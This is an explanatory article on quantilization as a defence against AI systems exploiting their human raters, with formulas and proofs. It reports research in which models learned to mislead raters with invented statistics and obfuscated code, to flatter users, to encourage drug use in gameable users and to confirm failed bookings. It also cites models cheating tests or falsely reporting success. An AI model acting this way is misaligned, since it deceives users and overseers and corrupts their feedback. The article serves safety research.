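# Quantilization as a defence against exploiting human raters

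## How AI systems come to exploit the people who rate them

Quantilization is a way of choosing among the answers an AI system could give. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a trusted system would ordinarily produce, instead of taking the answer with the highest score. Giving up the highest score can make sense because the scores for chatbots and similar systems come from people, directly or indirectly, and people make mistakes that a search for high scores tends to find.

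### From ratings to behaviour

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, usually go through a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this stage into three steps. Developers first collect sample answers from an existing model and ask people to judge them, often by choosing the better of two. They then use those judgements to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how a person would judge answers nobody has rated. They need the reward model because collecting human judgements for every answer produced in training would be too slow and expensive. Finally, they adjust the original model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely.

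In the middle step, the reward model gives each answer a score, and developers tune it until the gap between two scores matches how often people prefer one answer to the other. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of d corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that a rater picks the higher-scored answer. If raters choose answer A over answer B three times in four, the gap is about 1.1. The fit doesn't take into account why raters preferred A.

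Developers can also use the scores without further training. In a procedure called best-of-n, they draw several answers to each question and show the user only the one with the highest score. Or they can compare finished versions of a system and release the one that users like best. Both are forms of selection, since they make highly rated answers more common.

A policy is any rule that turns a situation into an action or an answer. The rule may be random. A language model, for example, can answer the same question differently on different tries. The base policy D is the ordinary, trusted policy that supplies candidate answers before any selection. An answer's rating U is the score given by human raters or by a reward model standing in for them. Its true value U\* is how good it is by the standard the raters should have applied. Rating error is U − U\*, which is positive when raters overrate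 an answer. An exploit is an answer that earns a high rating by triggering a rater's mistake.

"True value" is clear in many experiments, where a program either passes its tests or fails them, but it is less definite for harder questions. For these, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest using the judgement a person would reach if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and as long as they liked to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for real people. They also explain why a system can exploit raters without intending to. A system that learns from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best, so it can produce plausible falsehoods without any plan to deceive.

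### The rater's mistake and the reward model's mistake

A high rating can be wrong for two different reasons. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep them apart by distinguishing three scores for the same answer: its true value, the score a human rater would give it, and the score that training actually uses. Write H for the human score. The rating error of a reward model then splits into two parts:

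U − U\* = (H − U\*) + (U − H)

The first bracket is the rater's own mistake, and the second is the reward model's mistake about the rater.

Selection can exploit errors in the reward model or in the raters' own judgement, but reward-model errors are easier to notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that scored well on a crude automatic measure but produced barely readable summaries, which any reader would reject. Developers can then collect new judgements and correct the reward model. Ye and Benton do this in rounds in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), because when they trained against a fixed automatic grader, the score from their "expert" (a stronger language model) rose and then fell within a few hundred steps.

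Rater error is harder to correct. Collecting more judgements from the same raters trains the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more accurately. The people who inspect the finished system can make the same mistakes, including, as Wen and colleagues note, the developers who spot-check it.

Random mistakes by raters are less dangerous than systematic ones. Suppose a hundred people score an answer, and each is off by a random amount of about one point. Their average is off by about a tenth of a point. If all hundred also add a point for flattery, the average still contains the whole point. Training a reward model on many thousands of judgements similarly cancels most random error but keeps shared biases. Even selecting answers on a single noisy rating does limited harm. It favours lucky answers along with good ones, but as long as the luck is unrelated to quality, the selected answers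 are on average no worse than answers picked at random. There is no such guarantee with systematic mistakes, because some feature of the answer triggers them and training can supply more of that feature.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this problem systematic human error. The institute assumes that the quality of a model's outputs is knowable in principle, and that the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. It aims to design the rating process so that limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots do less damage. Its proposals include pooling the judgements of several raters, weighting them by confidence and letting raters talk before they decide. Pooling works well against random error but does little to correct a bias that all the raters share.

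AISI credits Irving and Askell with the initial thinking on this. They listed several reasons why people give wrong answers even to direct questions about what is better: bias, lack of knowledge (such as that needed to judge whether an injury was medical malpractice), and problems too large for one person to work through, such as designing the best transit system. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a later paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, adds conflicts between people's values and the difficulty of reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

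Some systematic mistakes are familiar from daily life. People like to hear that they are right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 set of persuasion experiments, found in one statistical model that flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times as high. A confident tone also raises ratings, and Casper and colleagues note that models can sound confident when they are wrong. Longer answers get higher ratings too, and Wen and colleagues cite a model whose training on upvotes from a question-and-answer site made its answers longer and worse.

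Some work is also hard for people to check. Casper and colleagues report an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. In another of their examples, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same as grasping from the raters' angle.

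Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody makes it the target. Human approval may track quality quite well across ordinary answers, because most answers that people like are good. But an answer can also get a high rating by being overrated, and optimising for ratings rewards that too. When real improvement is difficult, more of the gain in ratings comes from overrating. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI systems that do research. It argues that training for approval removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper does not measure this effect, but the experiments on misled raters are consistent with it.

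### Experiments with approval as the target

Wen and colleagues ran the clearest test on real people. They trained two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from rival chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the second task. A pilot study had shown that people check code with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

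The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, gave them three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They approved more of the model's answers after RLHF in all three set-ups, but the answers' correctness barely changed.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
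|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reward-model error cannot explain this result, because the mistaken verdicts came from live raters and the models had never trained against them. The raters also spent no less time after RLHF than before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers used the true answers as the reward in a control run, the model's correctness improved and its remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward signal caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

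The raters' comments show how it happened. After training, the question-answering model backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selectively chosen quotations, and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and its predecessor's passed 58.3%, but the rater judged only the trained model's program correct.

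The models were small by today's standards, and the raters had limited time. More time would presumably have lowered the rates, though the summary evaluators who missed half the critical errors had no time limit.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a different source of ratings, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. They had a language model chat with users simulated by other language models, trained it on their ratings, and repeated the cycle. The conversations covered therapy-like talks, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. The starting model had already gone through safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and telling customers that a booking had gone through when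 the booking tool had returned an error.

Such behaviour can also be selective. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The trained model still gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. On standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, it scored no differently from the original model. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking customers out of booking instead.

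The study used simulated users whose feedback was exploitable by design, so it cannot show how many real users would reward such answers. The paper argues that a small minority of such users is enough. Paid raters are harder to exploit in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it and can only use tricks that work on raters in general.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between approval and candour. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction score. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

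### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after the model had started validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

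OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of a model update's sycophancy to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

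The same bias could also affect the decision to release the model. OpenAI first gave the candidate to a small group of users, who liked it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the favourable numbers. It had therefore used user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, and answers that exploit raters tend to do well at both stages.

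### What the measurements of 2026 add

Two studies from 2026 complicate the simple explanation suggested by work from 2023 to 2025, which was that training on people's preferences teaches models to agree because people like agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for instance a hesitant suggestion of the wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-n to a standard chat model. A larger n made sycophantic answers more frequent on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the rest. Their evidence about human raters is indirect, because it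 comes from reward models and from a proof that, under idealized conditions, a reward model leans towards agreement when the raters' own preferences do.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, graded answers from three public datasets of human preferences by how far they agreed with the user. They counted how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more and subtracted how often raters preferred the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was not a mistake.

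The margin varies widely around these averages, however. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The margin apparently depends a good deal on who was recruited and what instructions they received. The grading was automatic, though it matched human verdicts about 92% of the time in two checks.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found pressure to agree from sources other than human raters. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and a judge instructed to value qualities such as empathy or supportiveness may reward agreement. The team selected instructions of this kind to provoke the effect, and training a small model under them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with training under instructions that played down the same qualities. Placing a description of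 the user just before the question had a larger effect, averaging 6.97 points across 14 models, without further training or selection.

The older experiments still stand, since neither 2026 paper repeats the tests Wen and colleagues ran with live raters before and after training. But the claim that raters prefer flattery across the board has weakened. Rater error now seems strong for some questions and some groups of raters, and absent or reversed for others. A modest average error is little reassurance, because selection acts on each question separately and can exploit errors heavily wherever they occur.

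### How rare, and how near the top

Shapira and colleagues derive how much selection changes the frequency of a bad behaviour, and their formula shows what a defence has to reckon with. Take a single question, and let p be the share of the base policy's answers to it that are exploits. Training commonly rewards high ratings while penalizing departure from the base policy. In the ideal case this multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its rating, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let m₁ be the average weight of the exploits and m₀ the average weight of all other answers. The share of exploits changes by

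p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Selection makes exploits more common exactly when their average weight, m₁, is larger than the average weight of other answers, m₀. Suppose 1% of ordinary answers are exploits. If m₁ is twice m₀, selection raises their share to about 2%. If m₁ is a thousand times m₀, their share rises to about 91%. The rarity of exploits is therefore good protection against weak selection, but hardly any against a maximizer, a system that picks the highest-rated answer it can find.

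A defence that keeps selection close to ordinary behaviour therefore depends on how rare exploits already are in that behaviour. The evidence on this varies by task. Williams and colleagues began with a model that showed almost none of the conduct it later learned. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, raters accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers from models that had not yet gone through RLHF. Recent systems can also misbehave at the edge of their abilities. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT‑5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Selection has already shaped these finished products, but a developer might well use one as the trusted starting point for the next round.

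Whether selecting for high ratings favours exploits depends on where they fall in the ratings, as well as how common they are. Shapira and colleagues show that a few exploits with extreme scores can make strong selection increase exploitation, even where corrections score better on average. Suppose 1% of the answers from each of two base policies are exploits. A search for high scores will mostly find good answers if the exploits are scattered through the ratings, but only exploits if they fill the top 1%.

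## How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in 2015. She presented it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for the AAAI-16 workshop on AI, ethics and society.

### From utility functions to ratings

Taylor was concerned with badly specified utility functions rather than human raters in particular. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an expected utility maximizer takes the action whose outcomes have the highest number on average. This can cause harm when the function leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Similarly, a system built to cure cancer might reduce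 cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common.

Taylor's remedy combines the utility function with a distribution over ordinary actions, which could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The utility function gives higher scores to the effective actions in this set, and the weights keep bizarre ones rare. The designers don't have to list every harm in advance, as long as harmful actions are rare in ordinary behaviour.

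A human rating can replace the utility function, because the procedure only needs a number for each option. According to *Quantilization*, a topic page on the LessWrong forum, Taylor published a second post in January 2016 that presented quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. That framing fits human ratings as well as utility functions.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as U\* = U + I, where U is the explicit reward and I is an unknown remainder. If U is a rating, I is the rating error with its sign reversed, so a seriously overrated answer has a large negative I. A quantilizer never has to estimate I, and its procedure is the same whether the rater or the reward model made the mistake.

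People seldom crash markets, so a distribution of human trades contains few crashes. The analogy is weaker for tasks where ordinary answers mislead raters much more often.

### The definition

Consider a single question and all the answers the base policy D might give to it. A q-quantilizer orders them by rating and works down from the top until it has covered a fraction q of the base policy's probability. The rating at which it stops is the threshold M. More exactly, M is the lowest rating for which the base policy has a probability of at most q of producing something rated higher. The quantilizer then chooses answer a with probability

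Q(a) = D(a)/q if U(a) > M

Q(a) = 0 if U(a) < M

Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the top group sum to one. Every answer rated above M becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, no matter how far above M its rating is.

Several answers may have a rating of exactly M. Let s be the base policy's probability of an answer above M, and t its probability of an answer exactly at M. The answers above M use up s/q of the quantilizer's probability, and the tied answers share the rest:

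Q(a) = (D(a)/t) × (1 − s/q) if U(a) = M

Suppose raters award stars, and the base policy earns five stars 4% of the time and four stars 30% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer has its threshold at four stars. It returns a five-star answer 40% of the time and a four-star answer 60% of the time. Each five-star answer is ten times as likely as under the base policy, and each four-star answer is twice as likely.

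*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this rule, dividing ties in proportion to the base distribution. Carey follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily. Both versions satisfy the probability cap of 1/q, but they can behave differently when ratings are coarse. If 60% of answers would get a thumbs-up, including the 0.1% that are exploits, proportional sharing makes exploits about 0.17% of choices at any q up to 0.6. With q = 0.1, an arbitrary order that listed the exploits first would raise their share to 1%.

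At q = 1, the group contains every answer, and the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, the group shrinks to the highest-rated answers, and the quantilizer becomes a maximizer. Carey describes this limit as the optimal action in the base policy's "support", meaning the set of actions to which it gives some probability. The quantilizer cannot choose an answer outside this set at any q, but this rules out very little when the base policy is a language model, which typically assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

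### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose the base policy exploits its raters in 1 answer in 1,000, and the exploits always get the highest ratings. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of answers then chooses an exploit with probability 0.001/q, or 100% of the time if q is 0.001 or less.

| q | Group the quantilizer samples from | Exploits among its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all answers | 0.1% |
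| 0.5 | top half | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | top 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | top 1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | top 0.1% | 100% |

A maximizer does worse the harder it searches. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, and the maximizer draws N answers and keeps the highest-rated one. It exploits the raters whenever the draw contains at least one exploit, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 10% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. If exploits were ten times rarer, the maximizer would reach the same probabilities with about ten times as many draws.

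The example is a worst case for any q, because it puts every exploit at the top of the ratings. If exploits were spread evenly through the ratings, they would remain 0.1% of choices no matter how small q was. If they all fell below the threshold, the quantilizer would never choose one.

The average rating can only rise or stay level as q falls, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see no warning in any row of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism, describing the risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The change can be as sudden as the last step in the table, which takes exploits from one choice in ten to every choice. The paper also raises the question of how a developer would obtain a trusted distribution or estimate its expected error, an estimate the developer needs to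 set q sensibly.

### Why the random choice matters

Narrowing the choice to the top 10% gives no protection by itself. In the example, it increases the share of exploits, because the top group contains all of them and only a tenth of the other answers. A system that discarded the lower 90% and then picked the highest-rated answer would still be a maximizer.

The quantilizer limits exploits by choosing at random within the group, so differences in rating above the threshold don't affect its choice. If the threshold is 90 out of 100, an answer that scores 100 by deceiving the rater has no advantage over an honest answer that scores 91. Exploits are still 1% of the group, so the quantilizer picks them 1% of the time.

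The random choice also has to follow the base policy's probabilities. A language model can phrase the same exploit in thousands of ways, and if the quantilizer gave every distinct text an equal chance, each rewording would add to the exploit's share. When it samples in proportion to D, all the wordings together count for the 0.1% of probability that D gives them.

*Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples, while someone who searches hard for the best-looking one might end up choosing only among bad apples. The comparison depends on the size of the heap, and lowering q shrinks the heap by removing sound apples while leaving the rotten one if it looks good enough.

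Work on other selection rules also gives reason to distrust top scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies systems that control robots from images and written instructions. As the number of candidate actions grows, the top-scoring candidate becomes more likely to be one whose score is too high. The paper therefore tests a rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates, so that one overestimate doesn't decide the outcome.

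*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a measured benefit from hedging. In a test where the proxy score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a tuned hedging rule achieved 10% more expected reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. These hedging rules are not quantilizers, so the results support the case against always taking the top-scoring response but do not test the 1/q cap.

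### Choosing from a finite sample

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, but a developer can approximate a quantilizer by sampling:

1. Draw N answers independently from the base policy.
2. Rate all of them.
3. Keep the qN answers with the highest ratings, breaking ties at random.
4. Return one of those at random, with equal chances.

The system should give each kept answer an equal chance because the first step already drew answers with the base policy's probabilities, so a common answer will appear several times in the draw. With N = 5,000 and q = 0.1, the system keeps 500 answers. About five of them will be exploits, so it returns an exploit about 1% of the time. A maximizer given the same 5,000 answers would almost always return an exploit.

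*Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for an agent making plans in the wider world, where it is hard to sample the plans a sensible person might make or to calculate their expected utility. But it seems too pessimistic for chatbots, since developers who use best-of-n already sample responses and score them.

When N is small, the procedure only roughly matches the definition. Some samples contain few really good answers, so their top tenth can include answers from outside the top tenth of everything the base policy could say. At q = 0.1, the chosen answer falls outside the true top 10% about 35% of the time when N is 10, about 12% when N is 100 and about 4% when N is 1,000. An exact quantilizer would never choose these answers, so the procedure returns more mediocre answers than it should.

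The cap holds even for small samples, provided the draws come from the base policy. An answer appears N × D(a) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of selection, so the answer's overall chance of selection is at most D(a)/q. If qN is not a whole number, the developer should round it up, because rounding down can exceed the cap. For example, when q is 0.1 and N is 15, qN is 1.5, and keeping only 1 answer allows an answer to become up to 15 times as likely instead of 10.

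A small q also requires many rated answers. A 0.001-quantilizer needs at least 1,000 for every question, which in practice means using a reward model. When qN equals one, the procedure keeps only the highest-rated answer, which makes it the same as best-of-n.

Carey used a different approximation, which makes the selection during training. He ranked recorded human plays of simple control tasks and a pinball game by their explicit reward, then trained neural networks to imitate the best fraction. He names two sources of error that could undermine the theoretical guarantee: the system has only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. The second is more worrying for safety, because an imperfect imitator may do things that none of the demonstrators did, and the cap then no longer holds for it.

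### How quantilizing differs from satisficing

Satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of seeking the best one, is an older idea than quantilization. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, lists Herbert Simon's essay "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" among the first statements of the idea. Simon argued that the classic rules for rational choice require calculations that no human can do. He was concerned with the limited abilities of the person choosing, whereas Taylor wanted to restrain a system that might be very good at optimizing.

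MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, and the two can coincide. Suppose a satisficer draws answers from the base policy until it gets one rated at least 90. If a tenth of the base policy's answers reach that rating, the satisficer behaves exactly like a 0.1-quantilizer and exploits the raters 1% of the time.

Satisficers and quantilizers behave differently on harder questions, because a satisficer fixes the rating an answer must reach, while a quantilizer fixes how strongly it selects. Suppose that exploits are still 1 answer in 1,000, but no honest answer reaches the satisficer's threshold of 90. The satisficer keeps drawing until it finds an exploit, which takes about 1,000 answers on average. The 0.1-quantilizer's threshold drops to whatever rating the top tenth of answers can reach, and it still picks an exploit only 1% of the time.

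Satisficing also doesn't specify where the options come from or which acceptable one to take. A system that found its answers by searching for high ratings could return an exploit every time and still satisfy the rule. MIRI's account of Taylor's paper includes the related objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer and hand it the task, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a required level of utility.

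A quantilizer can avoid this if its base policy rarely delegates to maximizers. If the base policy delegates to one once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, however much the ratings favour it. Similarly, an AI agent that can run programs might write a script to generate thousands of answers and submit the one with the highest predicted rating. If its base policy does this in one task out of twenty, a 0.1-quantilizer could do it in up to half of its tasks.

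## What the guarantee says, and what it assumes

A quantilizer's protection comes from one inequality, which limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the base policy. This inequality holds however good or bad the raters are. A developer needs assumptions about the base policy and the raters' mistakes only to estimate how harmful or how good the chosen answers will be.

### Proof of the cap

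The probability cap is the claim that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every answer a. Answers rated below the threshold M have Q(a) = 0, so they satisfy it. Answers rated above M have Q(a) = D(a)/q, so they meet it exactly. That leaves the answers rated exactly M, which share whatever probability remains. Their formula from the definition can be rearranged:

Q(a) = (D(a)/t) × (1 − s/q) = (D(a)/q) × (q − s)/t

Here s is the base policy's probability of giving an answer rated above M, and t is its probability of giving one rated exactly M. The cap holds if (q − s)/t is at most 1, that is, if s + t is at least q. This is always true because M is the lowest rating with at most a fraction q of the probability above it. If answers rated M or higher had a total probability below q, the next rating down would also qualify, and M would not be the lowest.

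Now let c(a) be the harm that answer a does, on any scale that starts at zero, and let k be the average harm under the base policy. The quantilizer's average harm is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = k/q

The first step multiplies both sides of the cap by c(a), which is valid only if c(a) is never negative, so the result applies to harms but not to mixtures of harm and benefit. According to MIRI's description of Taylor's result, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

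Suppose a medical chatbot's base policy makes a dangerous error in 1 answer in 1,000, which counts as 20 units of harm, and a minor error in 1 answer in 100, which counts as 1 unit. The average harm is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 units per answer, so a 0.1-quantilizer averages at most ten times that, or 0.3 units. This bound holds even if nobody knows which answers contain the errors and the ratings don't reflect them. The same tenfold limit applies to every other kind of harm.

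Let the harm be 1 if an answer exploits the raters and 0 if it doesn't, so that average harm is the probability of an exploit. If the base policy exploits the raters with probability ε, the quantilizer does so with probability at most ε/q. The earlier example with one exploit in a thousand reaches this limit at every q in its table, so no smaller limit could hold in general.

Conversely, if a policy P never does more than 1/q times the base policy's average harm, no matter what the harm is, then P must obey the cap. To see why, take any answer b that the base policy sometimes gives, and suppose b does harm 1/D(b) and every other answer does none. The base policy's average harm is then 1 and P's is P(b)/D(b), so P(b)/D(b) can't be more than 1/q.

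Among the policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest average rating. The cap allows each answer a probability of at most D(a)/q. A policy therefore gets the highest average by giving the highest-rated answers their maximum probability and working down until no probability is left, which is how the quantilizer is defined.

### Ratings with errors in the worst places

A limit on exploits does not show that the chosen answers are any good. Taylor's post of January 2016 deals with this by starting from the accuracy of the ratings. She assumes that they are close to the true value on average over the base policy's answers:

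average of |U − U\*| under D ≤ k

Apart from this, the errors could be anywhere. To find a policy that does well wherever they are, she imagines an adversary who knows the policy and places the errors where they do the most damage. She aims to choose the policy P with the highest average true value against this adversary.

The adversary never gains by making an answer underrated, since that uses up some of the permitted error and makes P's choices better than they look. So it only overrates. Overrating answer a by one point uses up D(a) of the permitted average and lowers P's average true value by P(a). The most damaging place for the error is therefore the answer with the largest ratio P(a)/D(a). If the adversary puts all of it there, P can count on an average true value of

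(average rating under P) − k × (largest value of P(a)/D(a))

Of all the policies whose ratios are at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest average rating, as shown above. Its average true value is at least that rating minus k/q. So for any policy whose largest ratio is 1/q, the q-quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good, and the policy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer for some q.

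For example, suppose 90% of the base policy's answers get a rating of 5, 9.9% get 8 and 0.1% get 10, and the ratings are off by 0.02 points on average.

| Policy | Average rating | Largest ratio | Worst-case loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.30 | 1 | 0.02 | 5.28 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 8.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 7.82 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | −10 |

The ratings in this example are very accurate on average, but the maximizer's guarantee is very weak. An average error of 0.02 allows an error of 20 points on answers that make up a thousandth of the base policy's output, and those are the answers the maximizer gives. The table understates the possible error because it assumes the maximizer spreads its choice over all the answers rated 10. If the maximizer always gave the same one, and the base policy gave that answer once in a million times, the error could be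 20,000 points. When true value cannot fall below zero, the maximizer's guarantee is zero.

An answer that the base policy never gives can have an error of any size, since it doesn't affect the average. Carey points out that this also undermines some methods that look more cautious than maximizing, such as scoring each answer by its rating plus a bonus for resembling what people do, then returning the answer with the best total. If the options form a continuum, the base policy gives each one a probability of zero, so any rule that always picks one particular option has no guarantee. Long texts come close to this, because even a sensible page of prose is very unlikely to appear word for word.

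Taylor's version also lets the system do nothing, which is assigned a true value of zero. The system should act only if the best quantilizer's guarantee is above zero. A chatbot could use this rule to decide when to pass a question to a person.

The guarantee assumes accuracy only on average, and only over ordinary answers. Earlier theory often assumed that the error was below some fixed limit everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject this because realistic measures of success can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. They argue that designers choose a measure that works for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, someone designing self-driving cars to ease congestion might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. That link need not hold for driving that no human would do.

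Laidlaw and colleagues extend the argument to reward models. A reward model trained on samples from the base policy should agree well with its target on further samples, if it generalizes properly. That supports Taylor's assumption for the reward model's mistakes (U − H in the earlier notation), but not for the raters' own mistakes (H − U\*), which an accurate reward model reproduces.

### What the optimality theorem covers

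The theorem concerns a developer who knows very little. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, describes the situation as one where it is easy to specify a safe policy but hard to specify anything about the costs except that they are never negative. A developer who knows more can often do better. For example, if most exploits contain invented quotations, checking the quotations will remove those exploits without losing good answers.

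A developer who knew the distribution of errors would not need to choose an answer at random. In the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, one participant notes that the developer could calculate the best percentile and always take the answer there, but warns that the calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution.

The best policy also depends on how the ratings' error is measured. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its average squared error under the base policy. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so an adversary can't put as much error on a rare answer. An answer with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 can be overrated by 20 points if the average absolute error is 0.02, but by only about 0.63 points if the root-mean-square error is 0.02.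 Under this stronger assumption, a quantilizer's worst-case loss is at most the root-mean-square error divided by √q. For q = 0.1, that is 0.063 points, compared with 0.2 when only the average absolute error is bounded.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of selecting answers can avoid losses of this kind. To measure how far a better policy departs from the base policy, divide the better policy's probability of giving an answer by the base policy's, and let C be the average of this ratio over the better policy's own answers. For a q-quantilizer, C is at most 1/q. For any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of such a policy by at least a quarter of √C times the root-mean-square error. With C = 25 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least an eighth of the scale.

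Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same kind of adversary as Taylor but limit it differently. They assume that rating and true value have a known correlation r under the base policy. Rescale the ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let R be the new policy's average rating on this scale. For a single choice, the guaranteed improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of true value, is

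r × R − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − R²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (P(a)/D(a) − 1)² under the base policy. It depends on all the ratios P(a)/D(a), while Taylor's guarantee depends only on the largest, so the best policy under this formula is generally not a quantilizer. It makes answers gradually more likely, relative to the base policy, as their ratings rise, with no fixed cap on the ratio.

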